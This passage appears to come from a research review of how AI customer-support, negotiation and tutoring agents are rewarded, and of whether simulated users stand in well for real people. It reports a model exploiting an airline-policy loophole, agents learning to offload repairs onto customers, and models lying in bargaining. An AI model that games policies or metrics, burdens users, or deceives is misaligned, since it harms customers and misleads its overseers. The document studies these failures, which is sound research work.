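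They also entered nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, without training them for the market. The models lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of the larger models found a match only 2.5% of the time because its answers, on the researchers' computer, took longer than the 90-second limit, so the results partly reflect speed.

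## Customer support agents rewarded for resolution, 2024–2026

A support chat often ends when the customer stops typing, so the company has to guess whether the problem is solved, whereas a negotiation ends with a price or a refusal that both sides know about.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a coffee machine after three weeks. The chatbot says the limit is 14 days, but the shop allows 30. The customer gives up and closes the chat, then phones the next day and gets a refund from a member of staff. That chat gets very different results on five common measures.

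| Measure | What it counts | This chat |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Contacts that end without reaching a human agent | Success |
| Confirmed resolution | Contacts in which the customer says the problem is solved | Not counted |
| Assumed resolution | Contacts in which the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help | Success |
| Repeat contact | Customers who come back about the same problem within a set time | Failure, if the company connects the call with the chat |
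| Customer satisfaction | Ratings in a survey after the contact | Probably blank, or a low rating |

Containment and assumed resolution count this chat as a success because the customer gave up. Confirmed resolution avoids that mistake but misses people who got help and left without saying so. A customer request on Intercom's forum, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), points out that someone can also approve an answer and find out later that it doesn't work.

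Satisfaction surveys have the same timing problem, as the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment showed. They also have low response rates. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* promotes an automatic score that covers every conversation, about five times as many as surveys do.

### Where silence counts as success

Intercom and Zendesk, two companies that sell support software, charge for their AI agents by the resolution, so they have to define what counts as one. According to Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, Intercom first charged $1.90 per resolution for its agent, Fin, and later $0.99, while a resolution by a human costs roughly $10 to $15.

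Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes "hard" resolutions, which usually need the customer's explicit confirmation, from "soft" ones, in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. Fin's count includes both. In a forum thread, *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?*, an Intercom support engineer explains that a chat counts as resolved if the customer clicks "that helped" or leaves without replying, so the coffee-machine chat would qualify.

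Some conversations in which staff had to step in would also count as resolved. In 2025 an Intercom customer, bosbeest, complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* of paying for wrong answers that bosbeest's own staff had corrected before anyone asked for a human. Intercom then announced that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, but withdrew this in a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. It bills when the person asking gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help.

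It is less clear what happens if the customer phones the next day. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a forum post, describes Intercom as deducting a resolution when someone reopens the same conversation, and asks whether anybody measures returns through other channels. Another forum user believed that the charge is cancelled if the customer talks to staff within 24 hours, even on a new ticket. Intercom has marked as released the request to measure repeat contact after assumed resolutions, so its customers can apparently now check for themselves.

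Zendesk has used several definitions:

- **Suggested articles.** Zendesk counts a conversation as resolved if the customer clicks on a suggested help article, or presses "Yes, problem solved", and doesn't ask for help before the session ends. In its older web widget, closing the browser tab ends the session. A customer who opens an article, finds nothing useful and closes the tab is therefore a success.
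- **Email and web forms.** A forum reply in Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* gives the definition used in August 2025. The AI agent has to answer, no human agent may reply publicly within 72 hours, and a second AI evaluation then checks the conversation.
- **Verified resolutions.** Zendesk says that a language model verifies the resolutions it bills for. Robylon (2026), another vendor in the market, reports that since May 2026 Zendesk has charged only for these and no longer for conversations that were merely contained.

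Under the last two definitions, silence alone isn't enough. But the verifying model may receive only a polite question and a confident answer about a 14-day limit, and it couldn't detect the mistake without the shop's real policy. The phone call might not help either, because AppDirect's marketplace listing *Zendesk Automated Resolutions* states that visits through different channels count as separate interactions.

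Intercom also points out on Fin's comparison page that a vendor has a conflict of interest when its own AI decides which conversations the vendor can bill for. Intercom has since moved towards charging for "outcomes", which it says count when Fin completes an action it was configured to perform, even if the workflow includes a human agent. This should make it less costly for the vendor to hand a customer over to a person, but a completed action doesn't establish that the customer's problem was solved.

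### Checking the database instead

Researchers use a substitute with simulated customers and a result that a program can check. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the best-known one at Sierra, a company that sells support agents. It covers an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays a customer with a hidden set of instructions. After the conversation, the program calculates:

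reward = r_action × r_output

- r_action is 1 if the database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced, and 0 otherwise.
- r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows one return or exchange per order. To earn the reward, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64.

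When Yao and colleagues published the test, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but it had only about a 25% chance of solving the same task on all eight of eight attempts.

Flattering the customer does not raise this reward, because it doesn't depend on a customer rating. An agent that tells Davis her refund is on its way without entering the return leaves the database unchanged and scores 0. The same conversation could count as a success under both containment and satisfaction metrics.

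But an agent can pass the check without serving the customer well. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for good service, since an agent could enter a return without getting the confirmation that the policy requires. The information check only searches for the two numbers, so a message that swapped them would also pass. When the right response is to refuse, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the correct state.

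*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that checking the final state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. A rude agent that asks for the order number five times gets the same reward as a pleasant one that asks once. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) note that an agent that double-checks every request makes fewer mistakes but delays customers with unnecessary confirmations. Their system saves the extra checks for complicated requests, but the τ-bench score doesn't measure the benefit to customers with simpler ones.

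Some later work measures a little more. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) separately reports how often the agent conveyed all the essential information. The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), has AI systems build a support agent from a company's records, then tests that agent on simulated customers. It still compares the final database with the expected one, but language models also grade the messages against written criteria.

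### When the customer can act too

The customer in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers also have to operate their phones, as people do when they call about a broken connection. The simulated customer has a simulated phone with 30 tools, such as reading the status bar or switching off airplane mode. The agent has 13 tools for the company's systems, such as enabling roaming on the customer's line.

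Barres and colleagues build each task from small faults. Every fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more actions that repair it, and a condition that must hold at the end. A task might start with airplane mode on and roaming disabled, and require that mobile data be working by the end. Combining the faults gives 2,285 possible tasks, of which the standard test uses 114.

For the phone company, the reward depends only on the conditions at the end, regardless of who made the repairs or in what order. The agent can choose how to solve the problem, which the original check also allowed as long as the final database was correct. At first, models' success rate was about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled every tool themselves.

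### The ticket that couldn't be changed

A check can also reject a solution its designers didn't foresee. In the airline tasks, the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets any passenger change cabin and allows flight changes on every other class of ticket. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, therefore offered to upgrade the customer first and change the flights afterwards. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers had set refusal as the correct response.

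Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and presents the failure as a limitation of the benchmark. The model's system card, a technical report, is more critical. It describes the solution as a loophole that conflicts with the policy's apparent intent and shows a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also says that the model sometimes moved the customer back to a cheaper cabin afterwards.

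The policy's wording, which the launch post quotes, supports the upgrade. An airline might happily sell an upgrade to someone who needs another flight, but it would probably object if the customer could then downgrade, since nobody would need to pay for flexibility.

The system card lists a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one. But in the opening example of the original τ-bench paper, the agent refuses to change a basic economy flight and then proposes the same workaround. The airline's rules evidently left room for honest disagreement about what counts as a change.

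Anthropic submitted a corrected version of the airline tasks to the benchmark's designers.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. The corrections also fixed other errors in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes don't account for the whole difference. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

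These were test scores, but the same check can serve as a training reward, and the agent then learns to produce the outcomes that the designers listed as correct. Training on the original tasks would discourage the upgrade even for an airline that welcomed it. If a company objects to the upgrade, a simpler remedy is to explain the policy's purpose. Anthropic found that the model stopped looking for a route to a change when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent all such routes.

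### Rewarding the steps along the way

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on the τ-bench airline tasks. They tried adding rewards for individual steps to the single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each task. An action that exactly matched the annotated solution received 1, looking something up received 0.3, any other change to the database received 0.1, and an error received −0.1.

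The reward for looking things up was meant to encourage lookups, since an agent can't cancel the right booking without finding it first, but training made them less likely. The method calculates each step's advantage by comparing it with steps at the same point in other rollouts, then adds the advantage of the whole conversation. Nearly every rollout contained lookups, so a lookup's own advantage averaged only +0.05. In a failed conversation, the overall advantage was about −0.87, which brought the lookup's total to roughly −0.82. The average total over all lookups was −0.65.

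To correct this, Modecrua and colleagues examined 5,952 rollouts to find which steps distinguished successes from failures. Lookups were about equally common in both (50.1% and 50.0%), so they set the reward for lookups to zero. They lowered the reward for unlisted database changes from +0.1 to −0.1 because nearly all of these occurred in failed conversations. They also reduced the weight of the overall result on each step. The table shows success on the airline tasks from τ²-bench.

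| Reward in training | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Outcome only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Outcome and original step rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Outcome and corrected step rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

The original step rewards left both models worse than before training, but the wrong-way signal on lookups probably wasn't the main reason. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the larger model's 14-point gap between the second and third rows to a lower learning rate, which made each update smaller. They attribute 25% to effort spent on turns that don't decide the outcome and 5% to wrong-way signals.

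The corrected rewards beat outcome-only training by about two points, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 tasks tried four times each. The 66.7% is also the top of the range the paper reports for that version, which starts at 59.1%. An earlier run of the larger model with ordinary GRPO and only the outcome reward reached 54.0%, so the choice of algorithm and settings mattered at least as much as the step rewards.

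The test tasks may not have been entirely new. Modecrua and colleagues say that the training and test tasks don't overlap, but the airline domain in τ²-bench has the same number of tasks as in the original τ-bench and a database of the same size.

The corrected reward can penalize the agent for transferring a customer to a human, a side effect that a support manager might not want. The paper counts a transfer as an action that changes the database, so the agent loses 0.1 for making one unless the annotated solution calls for it. That may suit a benchmark with known answers, but outside it, an agent that isn't sure about a refund often should pass the customer on.

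Modecrua and colleagues also describe a customer who keeps praising the agent for being lenient while asking for cancellations. The untrained model took 56 turns and failed because it entered the wrong booking number. The trained model finished correctly in 28 turns. They present this as resistance to manipulation, but the untrained model's failure did not come from giving in to the customer.

### Getting the customer to do the repairs

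In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the phone-company tasks using PPO and the outcome reward, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The reward rose early in training, mainly because the agent increasingly told the customer to carry out repairs. The agent's own use of the company's tools declined.

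The agent has to guide the customer through some fixes, such as switching off airplane mode, because only the customer can make them. But it learned to do little else. Zou and colleagues read conversations from around the 60th update and found that the agent succeeded mostly on problems the customer could fix. It still struggled with those that required a change in the company's systems.

The reward allowed this because it checks only whether the phone works at the end. The agent gets the same reward whether the customer restarts the phone five times or the agent makes one quick fix, with no penalty for taking up the customer's time. The simulated customer also made this easy because it follows instructions without getting annoyed, whereas a real one might hang up after the second restart. Once a few conversations had succeeded this way, training reinforced the habit, and the agent had fewer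 chances to discover what its own tools could do.

Zou and colleagues kept the outcome reward and changed how it spreads over the conversation. Their method, AREW, marks some steps as helpful and others as unhelpful, then adjusts each step's advantage:

new advantage = old advantage + λ × u

For a helpful step, u is 1 divided by the number of helpful steps. For an unhelpful one, it is −1 divided by the number of unhelpful steps. For all other steps, it is 0. With three helpful steps and two unhelpful ones, each helpful step gets an adjustment of +⅓λ and each unhelpful one gets −½λ, so the adjustments add up to zero. The method therefore moves credit from unhelpful steps to helpful ones without increasing the conversation's total credit.

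In a version of the test without a customer, malformed, failed and repeated tool calls counted as unhelpful, and steps that matched an expected action for the first time counted as helpful. With the customer present, AREW gave more credit to the agent's useful tool calls. After 70 updates, the average reward was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training, and the agent used its own tools more and the customer's less. The difference is large, but it comes from a short period of training on one model.

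The remedy makes the agent better at its own half of the work, which indirectly spares the customer some effort, but it doesn't penalize the agent for demanding that effort. A company could add such a penalty by subtracting a little from the reward for every action the agent asks of the customer, much as the phone systems of the 2000s lost a point for every turn. The penalty would have to be small, or the agent would avoid asking for repairs that only the customer can make.

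In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench-style tasks. Success rose from 45.6% to 67.5% on retail tasks and from 31.0% to 46.5% on airline tasks, but stayed at 36.8% on telecom tasks. In one example of a telecom failure, the agent mistakes the customer's tools for its own and keeps trying to use them. If every rollout in a group fails like this, GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

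They solve this by stepping in when a whole group fails. One copy of the model, which can see the grading criteria, finds the decisive mistake. Another rewrites that step, and a third checks that the new version doesn't reveal the criteria. They then add the corrected conversation to the training data. They report that this outperformed the other training methods on all five of their benchmarks.

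### Pricing and management are not training

All of this training used simulated customers and a database check. A company with millions of real support chats could instead train its agent on whether each chat ended in a resolution. The published accounts of Fin and Zendesk's agents describe other uses for resolution data.

Some support companies use evaluations to choose between models. Anthropic, in its account of Intercom's switch to Claude, says that Intercom compared models this way and that its Fin agent resolves 51% of queries before any customization. OpenAI describes a similar process at Zendesk, which monitors resolution rate, speed and how often staff edit the replies, and can put a new model into service in under 24 hours.

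Companies can also improve the material the agent looks up, without changing the model. An Intercom customer on the forum thought their confirmed resolutions had risen from 15% to almost 30% because of a tool that turned old conversations into short reference texts.

Zendesk's "resolution learning loop" is the closest thing to a claim of training. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* says the company has yet to prove how autonomous the loop is. The name could equally refer to rewarding a model or to updating help articles automatically.

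None of these accounts describes a deployed support agent trained on resolution, containment or satisfaction, or documents harm from such training. They are mostly sales material and billing rules, so a company could well train an agent this way without mentioning it there. The best-documented case of a deployed model trained on its users' approval is still OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was for a general chatbot.

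Choosing models and prompts by their resolution rate can have some of the same effects as training on it, but more slowly. If a company tries ten prompts and one makes the option to talk to a person harder to find, that prompt may well have the highest rate of assumed resolutions. The company may then keep it, even if nobody meant to trap customers. Comparing the prompts by repeat contact across all channels would give the company a better chance of noticing the problem.

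## Whether results with simulated people hold for real people, 2025–2026

Most of the negotiators, tutors, counsellors, persuaders and support agents of 2025 and 2026 trained against simulated people. Whether their results would hold for real people depends on three separate questions about a simulator:

- Does it talk like people?
- Does it rank agents as people would, so that the better agent in simulation is also the better one in practice?
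- Does an agent that trains against it do better with people afterwards?

The easiest check on a simulator is whether it talks like real people, because that only requires comparing transcripts. A simulator can pass this check and still be bad for training, because the reward depends on what the simulated person decides, and wording reveals little about that. For example, a simulated customer could write short, irritable messages like a real one and still accept every offer.

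Training also changes the agent. Researchers usually measure a simulator's realism in conversations with an ordinary agent, but training pushes the agent towards whatever raises its reward, including messages that nobody in the simulator's data received. Suppose a simulated seller responds realistically to 99 kinds of message out of 100 but always gives in when the buyer mentions a rival offer. This flaw would barely affect its score on a realism test. But if the agent tries that message during training, the reward will reinforce it until it appears in most conversations.

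An unrealistic simulator can also be good enough, as Schatzmann and colleagues' simulated caller was in 2007.

### People in place of simulators on τ-bench

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customers in all 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people attempting each task. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the database check stayed the same. The researchers also ran the agent with 31 language models as customers.

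The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, succeeding as much as 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. A typical one gave a name, email address, order number and order date in one message, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. The table compares people's messages with GPT-4o's.

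| Type of message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real people also complained more than simulated ones. One person wrote "This is ridiculous" and asked why the agent couldn't waive the fees, whereas simulated users tended to politely suggest an alternative. These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns.

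Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour, one compares ratings of the agent, and one compares the agent's success rates. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The success-rate score uses a calibration error. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the gaps between simulated and real results:

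calibration error = Σ (share of tasks at level b) × |success with simulator at b − success with people at b|

Realistic behaviour didn't guarantee a realistic success rate. GPT-5.1 behaved more like a real customer than GPT-4o did, averaging 71.5 on the four behaviour scores against GPT-4o's 65.7. But its calibration error was 17.2 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o and 8.1 between groups of people.

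Making the simulated customer more difficult didn't help much either. The agent did worse with four models fine-tuned to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, and one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers also told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

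People's ratings also differed from the database check's results. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check measures little of the quality people experience. The difference isn't always a fault in the check, though, because customers can't see the database. Some satisfied customers may have been promised a refund that the agent never entered.

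Because every person talked to the same agent, the experiment can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. A simulator that added 14 points to every agent's success rate would still rank them correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks with several agents and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

### Errors that cancel out, and errors that don't

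Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran each one five times with a simulated customer and took three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the average success rate in simulation was 50%.

With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is close to 50% only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The calibration error over all six levels of simulated success was 15.1 points.

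Chance probably explains part of the surprising results on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks may have been easier than they looked. The sample is also small, with only three tasks per level.

Results varied between groups of American users. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

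| Group | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The difference between the two dialect groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest African American group had only 22 people, so its result is less certain. Recruiting by race and dialect together makes it impossible to separate their effects. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between the four countries were smaller and not significant.

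A company that checked its simulator only against White speakers of Standard American English would find 50.6% where the simulation predicted 50%, and might conclude that the simulator was accurate. An agent trained against that simulator would be rewarded little for understanding the people it currently serves worst. Seshadri and colleagues didn't train agents, so their study doesn't show whether training would widen the gap.

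The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Behaviours that simulators leave out

An average can look right even if the simulator never produces some common kinds of behaviour. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, looked for these gaps in requests for help with coding and writing. They took 5,000 conversations of each kind from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. Their method has three steps:

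1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers.
2. A program turns the descriptions into numbers and sorts them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compare how often real and simulated users fall into each group.

If 10% of real users but 1% of simulated ones add requirements late in the conversation, the simulator produces a common behaviour too rarely. The comparison also shows which behaviours are common in simulation but rare among people.

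The resulting score is 0 when the two sets of users behave identically. Real users with similar goals scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing when compared with one another, while the closest simulators scored about 0.25 and 0.41. Larger models weren't consistently better simulators.

Comparing the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions made every simulator look close to real users. Two conversations about the same coding problem share a lot of vocabulary even if one user explains everything at once and the other has to be asked for details. A realism test based on wording could therefore miss the differences that make real users hard to help.

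A simulator can also be realistic in one setting but not in another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate users, was among the closest to real users in coding, but in customer service it scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index, far below the best general-purpose models.

A combination of two simulators that behaved differently matched real users more closely than either did alone. This suggests training agents against several partners, although Chawla and colleagues' bargaining agents became unstable when trained this way.

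### A writing assistant trained two ways

To find out whether training transfers to people, researchers have to train agents against different simulators and then let people use them. Suh and colleagues did this with a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained one copy against a language model instructed to play a user, and another against the same language model after fine-tuning it on real users' messages from WildChat. Both copies were otherwise trained the same way, in conversations of up to five turns. GRPO used one reward per conversation, the average score from two LLM judges.

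The judges knew the simulated user's goal, while the assistant had to work it out. The judges' score is still an opinion of the conversation, so it isn't strictly an outcome reward.

The next table gives the judges' scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, when each assistant talked to each simulator.

| Assistant | Tested with the role-player | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
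| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained against the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. They chose the reply they preferred at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

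| Comparison | How often people preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the role-player, or untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, or untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, or against the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training against the role-player raised the simulated score by 20 points but made no detectable difference with real people. The two trained assistants also scored almost the same with the role-player, 88.5 and 88.7, although people preferred one of them.

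The fine-tuned simulator clearly separated the two trained assistants, and in the right order. But it also gave the assistant trained against the role-player a 12-point lead over the untrained one, a difference that people didn't notice. The simulated user may not be the only cause of this mismatch, because the human study also replaced the LLM judges.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player by starting from real opening messages and giving it personalities such as "Be Impatient". This helped on WildBench, where language models grade answers to real requests. The assistant trained with personalities beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator. A larger role-player model brought no significant gain, but fine-tuning a larger model as the simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. Of the assistants trained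 against role-players, people tried only the one trained against the simplest, so it isn't known whether they would have noticed the benefit of personalities.

The study shows that the choice of simulator can decide whether training helps people. It is weaker evidence about outcomes, because people chose the reply they preferred and nobody assessed whether the finished blog post was better. Nobody checked for flattery or deception either, even though a reply can win this kind of comparison by praising the writer's idea.

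A realism score from another setting might have led to the wrong choice of simulator for the writing assistant. On the customer-service index, UserLM-8B, another model fine-tuned on WildChat users, scored 62.0 and GPT-4o playing a customer scored 71.2. Anyone choosing by that index would have picked a role-playing GPT-4o.

### Chess tutors and their simulated students

Chess suits this kind of experiment because a program can score every move. In the work that *StudentSim* reports, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois trained a simulated student on games from Lichess, an online chess site. They measured two abilities:

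- **Fidelity** is how often the simulator predicts the move a particular player made. It did so 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Maia2, a program designed to predict human moves.
- **Responsiveness** is how often the simulator switches from a wrong move to the recommended one after reading a tutor's advice. The figures were 91% for StudentSim, 72% for GPT-5.4 and 27% for Maia2, which can't read advice.

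Responsiveness, unlike fidelity, doesn't compare the simulator with real players. A language model wrote the chess advice after the games, and a chess program chose the recommended move, so the players could not have followed it. Real students misread or ignore hints, so a simulator that always followed advice would imitate them poorly but still get a perfect responsiveness score.

The researchers then trained chess tutors. The tutor sees a position and a wrong move from a real game, and writes guidance. The simulated student reads it and chooses another move, and the tutor's reward depends on how much the move improves. The researchers compared three tutors built from the same model: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and one trained with StudentSim. That StudentSim simulator modeled players in general, so the tutor didn't learn to teach one individual.

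Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' guidance without knowing which tutor had written it.

| Tutor | Guidance without misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Suited to the student (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

With 74 ratings per tutor, the percentages in the first column correspond to 56, 53 and 67 acceptable pieces of guidance. The tutor trained with StudentSim was clearly the best, but the simulated student may not be the main reason. The tutor's reward also included two scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one for describing the board correctly. The largest gains were in accuracy and personalization, which those scores reward directly. Its lead on the quality of the guidance was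 only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

The researchers argue that the extra scores are part of the simulator's value. The scores come from small additions that read the simulator's internal representations of the student and the board, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a fair argument for using an open simulator. But testing whether a more realistic student makes a better training partner would require comparing tutors trained with the same extra scores, or without any.

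Training and testing also used different measures. In training, the reward depended on whether a simulated student made a better move, while the human study collected experts' opinions of the written guidance. Nobody tested whether real students played better after reading the guidance.

### Agents tested on other simulators

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built a user simulator that is difficult in the ways real users are. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, including some in which users reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 common behaviours, such as adding requirements late or refusing to clarify a request.

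In tests across eight environments, an agent trained against the MIMESIS simulator scored higher than one trained against GPT-5.5 with each of nine other language models playing the user. It averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the GPT-5.5-trained agent. Its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its average rose to 31.09 when training also used coaching notes based on the simulated user's private reasoning.

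This is good evidence that the agent didn't just learn the quirks of one simulator, but weaker evidence about people, because all nine users were language models and may share faults. Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave alike. If all nine readily accept unsupported claims, an agent that makes such claims will do well with all of them.

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained against the role-player outscored the untrained one by roughly 12 to 20 points with all five simulators they tried, including two fine-tuned on real users' messages. Real people, however, did not prefer it to the untrained one.

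All five simulators, however, gave their highest score to the assistant that people preferred, though three did so narrowly. Phan and colleagues likewise compared two trained agents, so it is reasonable to expect from their result that the MIMESIS-trained agent would do better with people, although only a test with people can confirm this.

Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on τ-bench with 63.6% of people, and with 82.4% to 84.4% of the customers simulated by three commercial models. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2. If the 63.6% comes from the older agent, some of the gap may reflect a better agent rather than easier customers.

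### Bargaining with business students

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students on a business school's negotiation course completed 144 bargaining sessions with GPT-5. In one exercise, the student sold a property and only the price was negotiable. In the other, the two sides negotiated several terms of a job offer, so both could gain by trading concessions. The researchers based their main analysis on sessions in which roles and opening turns were balanced.

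| Exercise | Sessions analysed | GPT-5's share of the surplus | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property price | 68 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Job offer | 40 | 46.2% | 53.8% |

The difference in the job exercise wasn't statistically significant. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had extra instructions for planning and for tracking the discussion.

GPT-5 had also done best when language models haggled over a price with one another without the extra instructions, so it succeeded against both models and people. One agent isn't enough to show that the whole ranking would hold with people. About 92% of the sessions in each exercise ended in a deal, whereas many people had walked away from the trained negotiator of 2017. The comparison is loose because the newer sessions were coursework.

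Pairs of identical models are also poor substitutes for pairs of people. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%. A simulation could make bargaining look more or less cooperative than it is between people, depending on the model.

LLM judges also looked for lies in the negotiations between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% when it negotiated several terms and 50.4% when it negotiated only a price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or outside offers are harder to check in price haggling. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. This is a correlation among models, and students might be better or worse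 at spotting lies.

PieArena tested general-purpose models, so it doesn't show whether the results of training on surplus hold for real people. The same exercises could test this if students bargained with both the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained and the model it was trained from. This would also show whether saying "I can go no higher" works on people who have taken a negotiation course.

### Simulated students and listeners

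The tutoring results depend on simulators that have had little testing. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of simulated student with the students in real maths dialogues on language, behaviour and signs of what the student knew. Models that were only instructed to act as students did poorly in both automated and human evaluations. Fine-tuning and training on preferences gave much better but still limited results.

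Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor against a general-purpose model playing a student. The tutor has an incentive to give away answers whether or not the simulated student is realistic, but how much a good question helps depends on how realistic the student is. If the simulated student already has the knowledge and only needs a nudge to use it, training will favour nudges over the explanations that a confused person might need.

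Simulated listeners have a similar problem. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes experiments that recorded people's beliefs before, repeatedly during, and after a conversation. People fell into two groups according to how their beliefs changed. Language models instructed to play a listener didn't reproduce these changes. They scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference.

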